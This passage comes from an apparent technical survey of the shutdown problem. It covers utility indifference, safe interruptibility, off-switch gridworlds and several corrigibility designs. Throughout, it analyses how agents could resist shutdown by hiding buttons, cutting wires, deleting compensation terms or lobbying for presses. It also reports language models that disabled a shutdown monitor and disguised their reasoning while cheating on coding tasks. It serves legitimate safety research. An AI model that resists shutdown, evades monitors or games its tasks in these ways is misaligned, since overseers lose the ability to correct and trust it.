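- It is indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it values equally.
- Its rankings are transitive: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it likes better.

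Any preference about shutdown then leads the agent to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, so the agent is safe only if it has no preference.

The Second Theorem limits how often an agent can lack a preference about when it shuts down. It keeps Option Set Independence and transitivity and adds completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. Any lack of preference is then indifference, so a slight improvement to either option creates a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer in a life of given length. Each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent cares when it shuts down.

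By the Third Theorem, the agent will also give up some of what it values to change when it shuts down. Thornley also assumes here that the agent is patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now in return for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and sees no benefit in running for an extra step before shutdown if it discovers nothing in that step. It would then rather spend the first step preventing shutdown and discover 101 facts at the second than discover 50 facts at the first and be shut down. A more patient agent would give up more than 50 facts. Designers could train an impatient agent instead, but it would be less useful.

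Even an agent that happens to value stopping and continuing equally will prefer to continue if it can first invest a little to make continuing more valuable. Thornley therefore doubts that ordinary agents will refrain from resisting shutdown just because resisting takes resources. He also doubts that training them to dislike tampering would give real assurance. Nobody could tell whether an agent had learned a general aversion or only an aversion to the methods that came up in training, or whether the aversion would hold when an opportunity to tamper was unusually attractive.

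The theorems don't apply to Armstrong's compensation because, as Thornley observes, it violates Option Set Independence. Suppose continuing is worth 10, so the compensated agent also values shutdown at 10. A new opportunity then raises the value of continuing to 12, and the compensation raises the value of shutdown to match. The agent now prefers shutdown to the old plan worth 10, although it was indifferent between them before and neither has changed. This odd dependence on the available options keeps the agent balanced as its prospects change.

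In 2025, Thornley described exact equality as "a knife edge" and added that "we'll rarely get it". His own proposal relies instead on preferential gaps, which Thorstad thinks would sacrifice too much performance. Thornley's description fits any goal whose balance is fixed in advance, and most goals that an agent might pick up in training. It fits compensation less well, because a correctly calculated compensation term adjusts when the point of equality shifts, though it is hard to calculate the term correctly and keep it correct.

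### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad disputes what the First Theorem implies about disaster, but not its proof. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but when he tells it to drop one, it prefers to drop it and does so. The First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Like the dog, such an agent may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

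Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human can request a shutdown. The request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, so the agent may come to prefer stopping, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between tampering with a button and tampering with it after a request to shut down, which violates Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered.

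Anyone who infers from the theorem that an AI would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to catastrophe must also argue that the AI would badly misunderstand human preferences or hardly care about them. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad considers this a much weaker claim, because an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want without being a threat to their lives.

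The objection matters for estimates of how dangerous future agents will be. It is less reassuring for someone designing a compensation term, because the term is there in case U_N has left out something people care about. If U_N gives no weight to the catastrophe or to the request, the agent learns from a request only that a press has become more likely. An agent with too little compensation then has more reason to hide the button, since hiding it prevents more presses. Thorstad also addresses only the First Theorem, so the count of ties in the Second and the sacrifices in the Third still apply to agents that meet their assumptions.

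### Exact indifference and sensible bets

Even a perfect balance has a price. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers two conditions on an agent with a utility function U and some event, such as a shutdown, to which it should be indifferent:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
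- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected U than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

The second condition stops the agent from giving up utility just to change the chance of the event. An agent that met both conditions in every situation would need circular preferences, even though both conditions sound reasonable.

The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland. The agent should be indifferent to who wins, but it can make money by betting. It sends its bet by a courier, who visits one country and tries to persuade its king to surrender, so that country will probably lose. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

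| Courier visits | Bet on | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance Northland wins | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, the agent should bet on Southland, because that bet is worth 0.8 on average instead of 0.1. But a bet on Southland is worth 0.1 more if the courier takes it to Southland, whoever wins, so weak indifference favours sending him there. Northland will then probably win, so the agent should bet on Northland. That bet is worth 0.1 more if the courier takes it to Northland, so weak indifference favours sending him there, and the cycle repeats. A similar set of four actions exists for any utility function that values at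 least two outcomes differently.

The compensated agent avoids the circle by betting at any odds that the button won't be pressed. It would stake a million paperclips to win one, even if the bet stayed in a sealed container until long after the decision about the button and so had no effect on that decision.

Readers of the proof proposed several ways out. One reader rejects the betting condition. Suppose an AI is meant to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence sooner but also rewrites people's values so that they never want to shut it down. If a press is about equally unlikely either way, the condition favours the virus. This reader would instead judge each goal with a press or a non-press imposed, much as causal indifference does. That change alone would not rule out the virus, because it would still bring its benefits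 sooner with the button held unpressed, just as the reassuring reports still got supplies approved sooner.

Another suggestion is to apply the betting condition only to worlds where an "on" switch stays on. This removes the circularity, but according to a reply, the agent would then bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will switch it off.

The two best actions in the table are also tied at 0.8, and an agent that picks one arbitrarily makes one country much more likely to win. A reader noticed that tossing a coin between them is also worth 0.8 and gives each country an even chance. This works only if the two values are exactly equal. If one were slightly higher, the agent would have to lose a little money to stay impartial. The coin toss would also leave the agent's preferences among the original four actions circular.

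The proof means that a design must break at least one of the conditions, but it doesn't rule out a safe shutdown button. The paper recommends looking for designs that break the conditions in a limited, foreseeable way.

### Learning to ignore an interruption

So far, the agent has known what its actions are worth. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn this by trial and error from numerical rewards, and each interruption becomes part of its experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners never meant to discourage it from going out.

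Armstrong's earlier remedy was to give the robot compensatory rewards for each interruption. Orseau and Armstrong instead leave the rewards unchanged and ask whether the robot learns to expect interruptions, during which the operator's instructions temporarily replace its choice of action. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up behaving as well as an agent that will never be interrupted again.

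Whether it does so depends on one term in the learning rule. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, they move the relevant estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (estimated value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (estimated value of the next action actually taken)

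If an operator forces the robot to stop, a Q-learner may learn that stopping earns nothing, but it still values the situation by the best action available there. A Sarsa learner values the situation by the forced stop, so its estimate falls and it learns to avoid the situation.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a small example in which each step of delay halves a reward's value. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step without risk of interruption, which is worth 1.8 in total. Or it can earn 1 at every step, worth 2 in total, by passing through a place where an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. If the operator does this at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to take the first route, while Q-learning still values the second at 2.

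Sarsa counts an interruption as a loss, so it resembles an agent with too little compensation. A variant called Safe-Sarsa fixes this with a small change to the target. It replaces the action the operator imposed with one drawn from the agent's own policy, meaning one the agent might have taken without the interruption. No one has to calculate a compensation term.

The guarantees hold only in the limit of endless learning, in an environment with finitely many situations, each reachable from every other. The operator's command must also fail sometimes during training, though ever more rarely, because an agent that was always stopped at the same point would never learn what happens after it. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker guarantee to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether it holds for methods that adjust a policy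 directly.

They also acknowledge that an agent should prepare for some interruptions, such as a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown, and that this may need a completely different solution. Like a compensated agent, an agent that has learned to act as if interruptions never happen has no reason to prepare for one.

More basically, Arbital's article on Armstrong's method says that a more general intelligence would probably not ignore interruptions as Q-learning does. Q-learning ignores them because its learning rule assumes that it will always take the best action next, so it cannot represent being stopped. The article calls this a kind of blindness. An agent that understood what an off-switch does could foresee the loss before anyone had ever pressed it. News coverage presented the result as a general solution to the off-switch problem, but according to the article, Orseau and Armstrong are not known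 to have claimed this.

### The 2017 off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes safe interruptibility in a set of small tests for learning agents. In each test, an agent moves around a grid collecting rewards, while a separate score that it never sees measures whether it behaves as intended. In the off-switch grid, the agent must pass through a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted to reach its goal. A button elsewhere in the grid turns the interruptions off. Each episode lasts at most 100 steps, according to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), which rebuilt the grid for its own experiments.

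In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing stops the agent, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. The intended behaviour is to take the direct route and accept the risk of interruption. An agent that counts interruptions as losses will instead press the button unless an interrupted episode is worth at least 34 points, the value at which the direct route also averages 38. An interrupted episode earns far less than that because the agent never reaches the goal.

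Leike and colleagues tried two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and neither could solve the set of tests satisfactorily. These were small agents trained from scratch, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since given the same grids to language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines safe behaviour in the off-switch grid as remaining indifferent to interruptions and neither disabling nor avoiding the switch.

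The grid tests whether an agent resists interruption, but not what an indifferent agent does in a tie. The detour to the button lowers the score by four points, so an exactly indifferent agent strictly prefers the direct route. Even a badly compensated agent would pass. Pressing the button lowers the chance of an interruption from 50% to zero, so the compensation could be almost 8 points too low before the detour became worthwhile. Putting the button on the direct route, where pressing it would take no extra steps, would remove this margin.

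### When estimates do the choosing

If interfering with the shutdown button doesn't affect a Q-learning agent's normal rewards, its estimates for interfering and for leaving the button alone should approach the same value. During learning, though, the two estimates will almost never be equal, because each is based on different random experience. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so its tie-breaking rule hardly ever applies.

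Suppose an agent estimates the value of each action in the wire example by averaging 10,000 trials, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is typically off by about 0.01. If the errors are typically the same size for all four tied actions, each action is equally likely to come out on top. Taken together, many separately trained agents would appear to choose at random, and would keep running, against the overseers' wishes, in 23.9% of cases on average.

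A single agent, however, would behave consistently, choosing the action it overrated until further experience corrected the estimate. Underestimates can be slow to correct, because an agent seldom tries an action it underrates. One agent might leave the switch alone a thousand times while another, trained the same way but with different luck, might cut the wire every time, so overseers would learn little about the second agent from testing the first.

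Errors of this size also weaken the protection that small losses of utility provide. If hiding the button actually lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, estimates based on 10,000 trials of each action will still rank hiding it above leaving the switch alone about 24% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take about 108,000 trials of each. The errors can occasionally help by leading the agent to mend the wire, which it would never do under exact compensation.

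More training reduces the errors, but it only brings the agent back towards the tie. Orseau and Armstrong specify that their agents break ties "arbitrarily", and their definition of safe interruptibility compares agents by the reward they would earn without interruptions. If disabling the button didn't reduce that reward, an agent that disabled it could still count as safely interruptible.

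## Will the agent keep the compensation rule, and can designers choose the tie-break?

An agent that can rewrite its own code can remove the rule that makes it indifferent. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting its corrective reward, their name for the compensation term.

In the wire example, deleting the compensation term is another possible first action, so the agent values it at v_N like any other. Suppose the deletion takes no effort. Afterwards, the agent values its options without compensation and rates hiding the button highest, at 8.5. Hiding the button doesn't lower the value of the agent's work, so before the deletion the agent values deleting the term and then hiding the button at 10, the same as keeping the term and leaving the switch alone. Deletion is therefore one of the tied options. It is more harmful than an ordinary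 unlucky tie-break because the agent then prefers to hide the button, and a default of leaving the switch alone no longer restrains it.

The tie is exact only if the uncompensated agent does the work as well as the compensated agent would. Suppose hiding the button lowered the value of the work by 1. The uncompensated agent would still hide it, since that is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−5) = 7.6, and the next best option, mending the wire, is worth 4.995. But the compensated agent values hiding the button at 9 rather than 10, so it would give up as much as 1 to keep its rule.

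The robot at the concert has a similar but tiny reason to keep its corrective reward. If it deleted the reward before the guests arrived, it would give everyone a wristband, and its chance of losing a point to a spot check would rise from 1 in 300 to 1 in 200 per guest. That expected loss of 1/600 of a point per guest is its only reason to keep the reward. Once it has finished at the door, it can delete the reward without losing anything.

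### Recalculating the term

The compensation term also has to change as the agent's prospects change, and an agent that plans ahead has to evaluate those changes. Arbital's article on Armstrong's method describes a dilemma in which the agent either disapproves of its own later compensation values or stops caring about shutdown.

In the earlier case, the value of the agent's work falls from 10 to 7. Recalculating the compensation term, from 15 to 12, makes a press and no press equally good again. Under the old term, however, provoking a press is 1.2 better than leaving the switch alone. Today's agent therefore wants its later self to provoke a press, and would give up as much as 1.2 to prevent the recalculation, which would remove its later self's reason to do so.

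Alternatively, the agent could value each future using whatever compensation will apply there. It would then approve of every recalculation but, as Yudkowsky and Fallenstein objected, it would have no reason to keep the code that shuts it down.

### Cancelling only part of the shutdown value

Armstrong and O'Rourke briefly suggest, as a remedy, that the corrective reward could cancel slightly less than the whole value of the new goal, leaving a small share, ε. They expect this to make the rule more stable, and think the agent would probably still pursue the old goal before the switch and the new one after it.

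For the shutdown button, the compensation term becomes

f(a) = v_N(a) − (1 − ε) × v_S(a)

and the expected utility of a first action is

(1 − p) × v_N(a) + p × [v_S(a) + v_N(a) − (1 − ε) × v_S(a)]

= v_N(a) + ε × p × v_S(a)

where p is again the chance of a press. An accidental error of e in the compensation adds e × p to an action's value. Here the designers have chosen an error of ε × v_S(a), which is larger for actions that make a shutdown go worse.

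| First action | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.01, and hiding costs 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 9.975 | 9.975 | 9.875 |
| Hide the button | 9.995 | 9.985 | 9.975 |
| Provoke a press | 9.955 | 9.955 | 9.775 |
| Cut the wire | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Test and mend the wire | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9.99 |

With ε at 0.01, the agent loses 0.475 by cutting the wire, and copper worth 0.01 no longer makes up the difference. The same share gives the agent a reason not to damage its own shutdown code, because it would also lose 0.475 if it made the code ignore every press.

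But the agent now narrowly prefers hiding the button to mending the wire. It slightly dislikes being told to stop while the wire may be faulty, and it can avoid that by mending the wire or by preventing the press. Hiding the button prevents the press and loses less utility than mending does. If hiding lowers utility by 0.01, or if ε is above 0.02, the agent prefers mending.

However, a larger ε increases how much normal utility the agent will give up to hide the button if it can't mend the wire. The limit is 2ε, which is 0.02 in the first column and 0.1 in the last. The zero point of the shutdown scores also matters again. With ε at 0.01, adding 1 to every U_S score would make mending the wire and then provoking a press the best option, at 9.999. With the original scores, an agent that has mended the wire is still indifferent between hiding the button and leaving it in view, because a shutdown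 that is certain to follow a press scores 0, however likely the press is.

Holtman tried a related design in the simulated car factory, with the whole compensation term scaled to 90%. The agent could build a second assembly line run by either a subagent that stopped on a signal or one that never stopped. Both kinds took equal resources to build, and a fully compensated agent was indifferent between them. The partly compensated agent built the one that stopped, but it also lobbied for a later button press in two time steps.

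A default that applies only to ties has no such side effects, but any gain, however small, overrides it. If designers attach a value to the tie-break, it can outweigh small gains, but it then becomes a small preference that the agent will also act on when there is no tie.

### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman reached a more favourable result, in which a compensated agent has its own reasons to protect its shutdown goal. The 2015 model places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent never has to protect it. Holtman placed the function inside the world, where the agent, people or an accident could change it. The agent judges every such change by its current goals.

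The result depends on what the compensation term subtracts. Armstrong and O'Rourke subtract what the agent's own later behaviour will earn under the new goal. Holtman subtracts what an agent with an undamaged shutdown goal could earn from the same situation. Suppose that something corrupts the agent's shutdown goal in the wire example, so that it keeps the machinery running after every press, which scores −100:

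- With the first rule, the agent gets −100 + 10 + 100 = 10 after a press, so the damage doesn't matter to it.
- With Holtman's rule, an undamaged agent would have scored −5, so the agent gets −100 + 10 + 5 = −85.

Holtman's agent expects −37.5 if its shutdown goal is corrupted and 10 if it isn't, so it has a strong reason to prevent the corruption. The compensation covers only the loss that an agent with an intact shutdown goal would also have suffered. But this rule doesn't protect the wire. If the agent cuts the wire, even an agent with an intact shutdown goal could not stop the machinery, so the compensation covers the whole loss and cutting the wire is still worth 10.

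In the factory, the agent was indifferent to a change that raised the shutdown goal's score for petrol cars from −2 to 0.5, because it would still build electric ones, which scored 1. It refused to raise the score to 1 or more. Holtman proves that the agent has an incentive to refuse a change to the shutdown goal whenever the button might be pressed and the changed goal would lead to worse decisions by the old standard.

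The compensation term has weaker protection. Holtman simulated a visitor, the "Bribal Cat", who offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the term. The agent turned down four cars and accepted six. After deleting the term, it gave up part of its output in five time steps to lobby for a later button press, which was a waste by its original goals. The bribe had to make up for that waste, much as in the case where hiding the button lowers the value of the work by 1.

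Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, and the agent refused offers of fewer than 5,006 cars, each worth 2. However, an agent with such a large penalty may devote a lot of resources to defences against unlikely accidents, such as a meteorite strike. It will also give in to blackmail, handing over two cars to anyone who threatens to alter its goals otherwise, even if the threat isn't very credible.

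### Upkeep and further ties

To make the agent maintain its equipment, Holtman added a second penalty. At each step before a press, the agent loses 10,000 if an agent with only the shutdown goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The same penalty applies in the imagined future without a press that the agent uses to calculate its compensation, so the agent is indifferent to when the press happens. In one simulation, an outside process was going to destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars, and preventing this meant giving up one car's output. The agent prevented it only when the penalty was included.

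In the wire example, the outcome depends on the minimum. If it is −1, a wire with a 5% chance of a fault falls below it and the agent mends the wire. If it is −10, the faulty wire meets the minimum and the agent leaves it alone, though it still won't cut the wire for copper. The penalty doesn't discourage the agent from hiding the button or provoking a press in either case. It is also large enough that the agent would give up too much to avoid it. An agent whose work is worth 10 would give up 0.01 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of incurring the penalty once, and all 10 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance.

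Holtman's proofs use an explicit tie-breaking rule. If several actions are equally good, the agent takes one that leaves its reward function untouched, if there is one. Holtman suggests breaking any remaining tie by choosing the shortest sequence of commands, and then the first in alphanumerical order. The rule is meant to make two agents with the same preferences act identically, so that the proofs can compare them. Preferring short sequences might also help protect the button, since interfering with it usually takes extra commands, but it would not help if the quickest way to do the job meant cutting the button's wire.

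The proofs assume that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function untouched, which fails if an attacker can make tampering the better option. They also assume that neither the scores nor the physical world depends on which reward function is installed in the agent.

Holtman found that dropping the last assumption leads to what he calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent builds a device that would slow electric car production if it detected an agent with only the shutdown goal. The real agent never has only that goal, so the device never operates. But the compensation term subtracts what such an agent could achieve, so the device raises the compensation by lowering that amount. In simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier. Holtman removed the incentive by changing the calculation so that no detector could distinguish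 the imagined agent from the real one.

Holtman concludes that the agent meets all five of the 2015 conditions, plus a sixth that covers upkeep. The argument is weakest for subagents. The upkeep penalty makes the agent avoid an unstoppable production line that builds petrol cars, but not one that builds only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop or redirect, since their own plans may change, which is plausible but goes beyond what the proofs establish. The conditions on preventing and causing a press still depend on designers ensuring that interference lowers the agent's utility.

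### A bonus that every plan can earn

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, gives the tie-break a value without making the agent care about the chance of a press. The designers first let the agent refuse any change to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty, so it has no reason to use resources to prevent requests. They then score each plan by what it would achieve under the original goal if the agent refused all changes, and they use that score even if the agent accepts them. Accepting and refusing therefore score the same, and a small bonus, δ, for accepting breaks the tie.

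The agent can combine acceptance with any plan, so every plan can earn the bonus, whether or not a request ever comes. Provoking or preventing a request earns nothing extra. The agent receives its score when it selects a plan, before carrying it out, and cares about nothing that happens afterward. Changing its goal or scoring system therefore can't raise the score it has already received.

The bonus settles only whether the agent accepts or refuses changes. In the wire example, if the agent accepts changes, leaving the switch alone, hiding the button, provoking a press and cutting the wire are each worth 10 + δ, so the original four-way tie remains. Mending the wire is worth 9.99 + δ. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the design doesn't strictly discourage preventing updates when doing so loses the agent nothing, and concludes that disrupting the update system must lose it at least a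 little value. If the copper in the wire is worth 0.01, the agent cuts the wire, and its willingness to accept a shutdown then has no effect.

The agent can also be indifferent between keeping the compensation rule and dropping it. The score is calculated on the assumption that the agent will go on to pursue its original goal, so replacing the transformed goal with the original one would not change the score if the replacement took no effort.

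To handle subagents, Hudson penalizes any action that creates an agent without the same property, and makes the penalty larger than the difference between the best and worst plans. In the construction project, this would stop the agent from building machines that ignore the button, since they save only 0.01. But the theorem assumes a known list of such actions. Hudson leaves a full definition of them to later work and suggests, for now, listing actions that train a neural network on a goal without the property.

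Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. The first adds a second, unauthorised source of interruptions to the 2017 off-switch test. The agent should disable the unauthorised source and accept the authorised one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so, while agents trained with the alternatives, including fixed rewards for accepting updates and a hard-coded rule to accept them, almost never did. In the second, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. Large rewards for updates worked about as well as the transformation overall, but agents with those rewards often passed over ripe fruit next to them to seek an update.

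Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of runs. When the prompt described the transformed goal in place of the original, the rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92.2% of runs, as the original goal required. The models can evidently follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but the experiment didn't test whether training would give them that goal.

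### Ranking the goals

Another way to control ties is to rank several goals, so that a lower goal decides only between options that tie on every higher one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, ranks five, from highest to lowest:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the chance of a successful shutdown the same as if the agent had done nothing.
3. Say only true things.
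4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The agent still maximises one total, but the goals' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the safety goals. The smaller a loss can be, the further apart the weights must be. If the task is worth at most 10 and the smallest penalty for a side effect is 0.05, the fourth goal needs more than 2 × 10 ÷ 0.05 = 400 times the weight of the fifth. If penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough. Nayebi suggests rounding every small effect up to a fixed minimum, or ignoring effects below some margin. The second option creates new ties, because all effects within the margin count equally and the task decides among them.

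Nayebi proves that, with these gaps, every optimal policy in a single round waits for approval, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth and minimises side effects, so the result doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule. Cutting the wire would lower the chance of a successful shutdown from 95% to zero, and no amount of copper can offset that. The fourth goal can penalise any change the agent causes in the chance of a press, which would rule out hiding the button and provoking the overseers. It can also penalise changes to the goals or their weights, which gives the agent a reason to keep the compensation rule.

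But the second goal penalises improvements as well as damage. Mending the wire raises the chance of a successful shutdown from 95% to 100%, and the agent loses 0.05 on that goal, just as if it had lowered the chance to 90%. The agent therefore leaves the fault alone, even if mending the wire would help with its work. If the wire would otherwise corrode, the goal also penalises preventing the corrosion, because that changes what would have happened.

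The third goal doesn't require the agent to report the fault either. Silence involves no false statement, so it ties with an honest warning on truthfulness. If the two also tie on the other safety goals, the agent chooses whichever is better for its task, so it stays silent if the repair would lose it an hour's work.

A second theorem allows for errors in learning the goals and in planning. Nayebi bounds the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or causes a forbidden side effect by the size of the errors times a factor that shrinks as the gaps widen. If that factor is 1, a combined error of 0.01 allows a failure in at most 1% of single rounds. The bound weakens quickly as tasks get longer, so the errors must be extremely small for the theorem to guarantee anything about long tasks. If the agent discounts each later round by 10%, one part of the formula alone multiplies the bound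 by about 17 over ten rounds and about 1,700 over fifty.

Nayebi defines the action of creating a subagent so that the new agent inherits all five goals. Designers would still have to recognise every way of creating an agent, as they would with Hudson's list. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker overwrites the goals, no general procedure can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave, though auditors can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

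### Making safety a constraint

Carey and Everitt's constrained optimisation makes ties harmless in a different way. It allows only policies that are obedient, keep the human vigilant and are cautious. Several of these policies may tie on the agent's normal goal, but whichever one the tie-breaking rule selects will have all three properties.

In the wire example, suppose the agent's work earns it nothing once the machinery stops, and a shutdown is neutral for the overseers. Leaving the wire faulty or cutting it breaks the obedience constraint. Mending the wire and hiding the button breaks the vigilance constraint, because the overseers would often fail to ask for a shutdown they wanted. Mending the wire and provoking a press is allowed, since a vigilant human may ask for more shutdowns than necessary, but it is worth only 0.1 × 9.99 = 0.999 to the agent. Mending the wire and leaving the button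 in view is worth 0.5 × 9.99 = 4.995. The agent therefore chooses this last option, which is what the overseers want, and no tie remains among these options.

However, this agent is not indifferent to the button. Without the vigilance constraint, it would mend the wire and hide the button, a plan worth 8.991, so it has a reason to look for gaps in the constraint that would let it avoid a press. Soares and colleagues rejected explicit penalties for manipulation because of the same danger.

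Much then depends on how obedience, vigilance and caution are defined. Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other agents. Vigilance and caution depend on what the human truly values, and Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes for them. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, interpretability tools could help detect lies, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, because the definition requires the human to be vigilant with certainty.

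Even a perfect definition would permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would have no reason to shut it down if the overall result was good.

The guarantee also applies only if at least one policy meets all three constraints. No real wire is certain to work, so designers would have to allow some rate of failure, and the agent would then have a reason to use the whole allowance. If they allowed a 5% failure rate, the faulty wire would qualify, and the agent would leave it unrepaired. Leaving it would be worth 5.25 to the agent, because the machinery would sometimes keep working after a press, while mending it would be worth only 4.995.

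## Does training an agent to choose at random remove the problem?

Penalties, ranked goals and constraints all require designers to define what counts as tampering, shutdown or vigilance. Thornley asks them to specify much less. They train the agent to have no preference about when it shuts down by rewarding it for choosing at random between an earlier shutdown and a later one. The agent therefore learns to choose at random, whereas for a compensated agent random choice was only one possible tie-breaking rule.

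Thornley calls the target condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one run of the agent, up to shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer one run to another of the same length, for instance because the agent makes more paperclips or earns its user more money in that run. It has no preference between two runs of different lengths, however much better one of them seems.

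### No balance to calculate

Suppose an agent makes 5 paperclips in a short run and 20 in a long one. To make the agent indifferent, compensation has to add exactly 15 to the value of the short run. If the long run would actually yield 21, the agent again has a reason to resist shutdown. A POST-agent has a preferential gap between the two runs, so it lacks a preference between them whether the long run yields 20, 21 or 2,000 paperclips. Its designers therefore don't have to work out how much compensation would make the two runs equal in value.

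Gaps in human preferences usually close once one option becomes enough better or worse. Thornley might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, even if the mint had chocolate chips, but would always take the pistachio if the mint had raisins. The gaps that POST requires persist however much better or worse either option becomes.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would choose the former every time, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent whose code takes the first of several equal options therefore prefers that option by this definition, though not by Danan's. Thornley's definition suits engineers who care only about what the agent does, and it gives them an observable behaviour to train for.

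### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley argues that an agent trained to choose at random between short and long runs need not resist shutdown about half the time, because it will rarely face such a choice outside training. In training, one action leads to shutdown after the first step and another to shutdown after the second. In the wider world, resisting shutdown might leave a 1% chance of an early shutdown and not resisting a 99% chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. A competent agent should never give any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind. Thornley counts two options as having the same length if they leave the same lengths possible, so the agent can prefer one of them instead of choosing at random.

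To work out which option the agent will prefer, Thornley imagines an ice cream shop that gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. For a dollar, the seller will bias the wheel towards any flavour the customer names. A customer with no preference among the flavours keeps the dollar. If the agent has no preference among shutdown times, it will not give anything up to make one of them more likely.

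Thornley calls this property neutrality. A neutral agent always chooses one option over another if it is better given some shutdown time and at least as good given every other. The proof relies on the principle behind the ice cream example and on some conditions that extend POST to cases where the run is uncertain. Thornley expects competent agents to meet these conditions anyway. Training should encourage the ice cream principle, since an agent that fetches coffee would lose reward if it bribed the barista to hand it a particular one of two identical cups.

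Neutrality alone leaves many ordinary decisions open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, because investing is worse if shutdown comes first and better if it doesn't. Thornley adds a few more conditions and derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up an option's expected value given each shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can give the shutdown times different weights during training, but the agent's own actions never change those weights.

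Thornley points out that an agent following this rule has complete preferences over the options it will face in use. Gaps in its preferences matter during training, when the agent learns from them to ignore the chance of each length. After training it maximises a total, so two options with the same total are tied in the ordinary sense.

The rule also resembles the fixed weights that Arbital considered for the normal and shutdown goals, and it likewise encourages the agent to manage the news. In Thornley's example, a coin toss decides whether the agent's last step will earn $3 or nothing. After a good toss, the agent has an 80% chance of shutting down before that step. In advance, it can build a robot that resists shutdown only after a good toss, cutting that chance to 20%. A larger share of late shutdowns then follow good tosses, which raises the average value of late shutdowns from 2.5 to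 3.33, while early shutdowns are still worth 2.

The agent builds the robot if it is free. With equal weights, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot, because the price is subtracted from both values. Thornley expects such devices to cost enough to deter the agent. If they don't, the agent will choose the cheapest method, which is unlikely to include hiding it.

### A reward that falls with repetition

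Standard training tends to produce an agent that always takes the same action in the same situation. To get random choice, Thornley, Roman and colleagues introduced a different reward in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They called it DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times without being able to tell which lengths it chose before. On run number i, a coin of value c earns it

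λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

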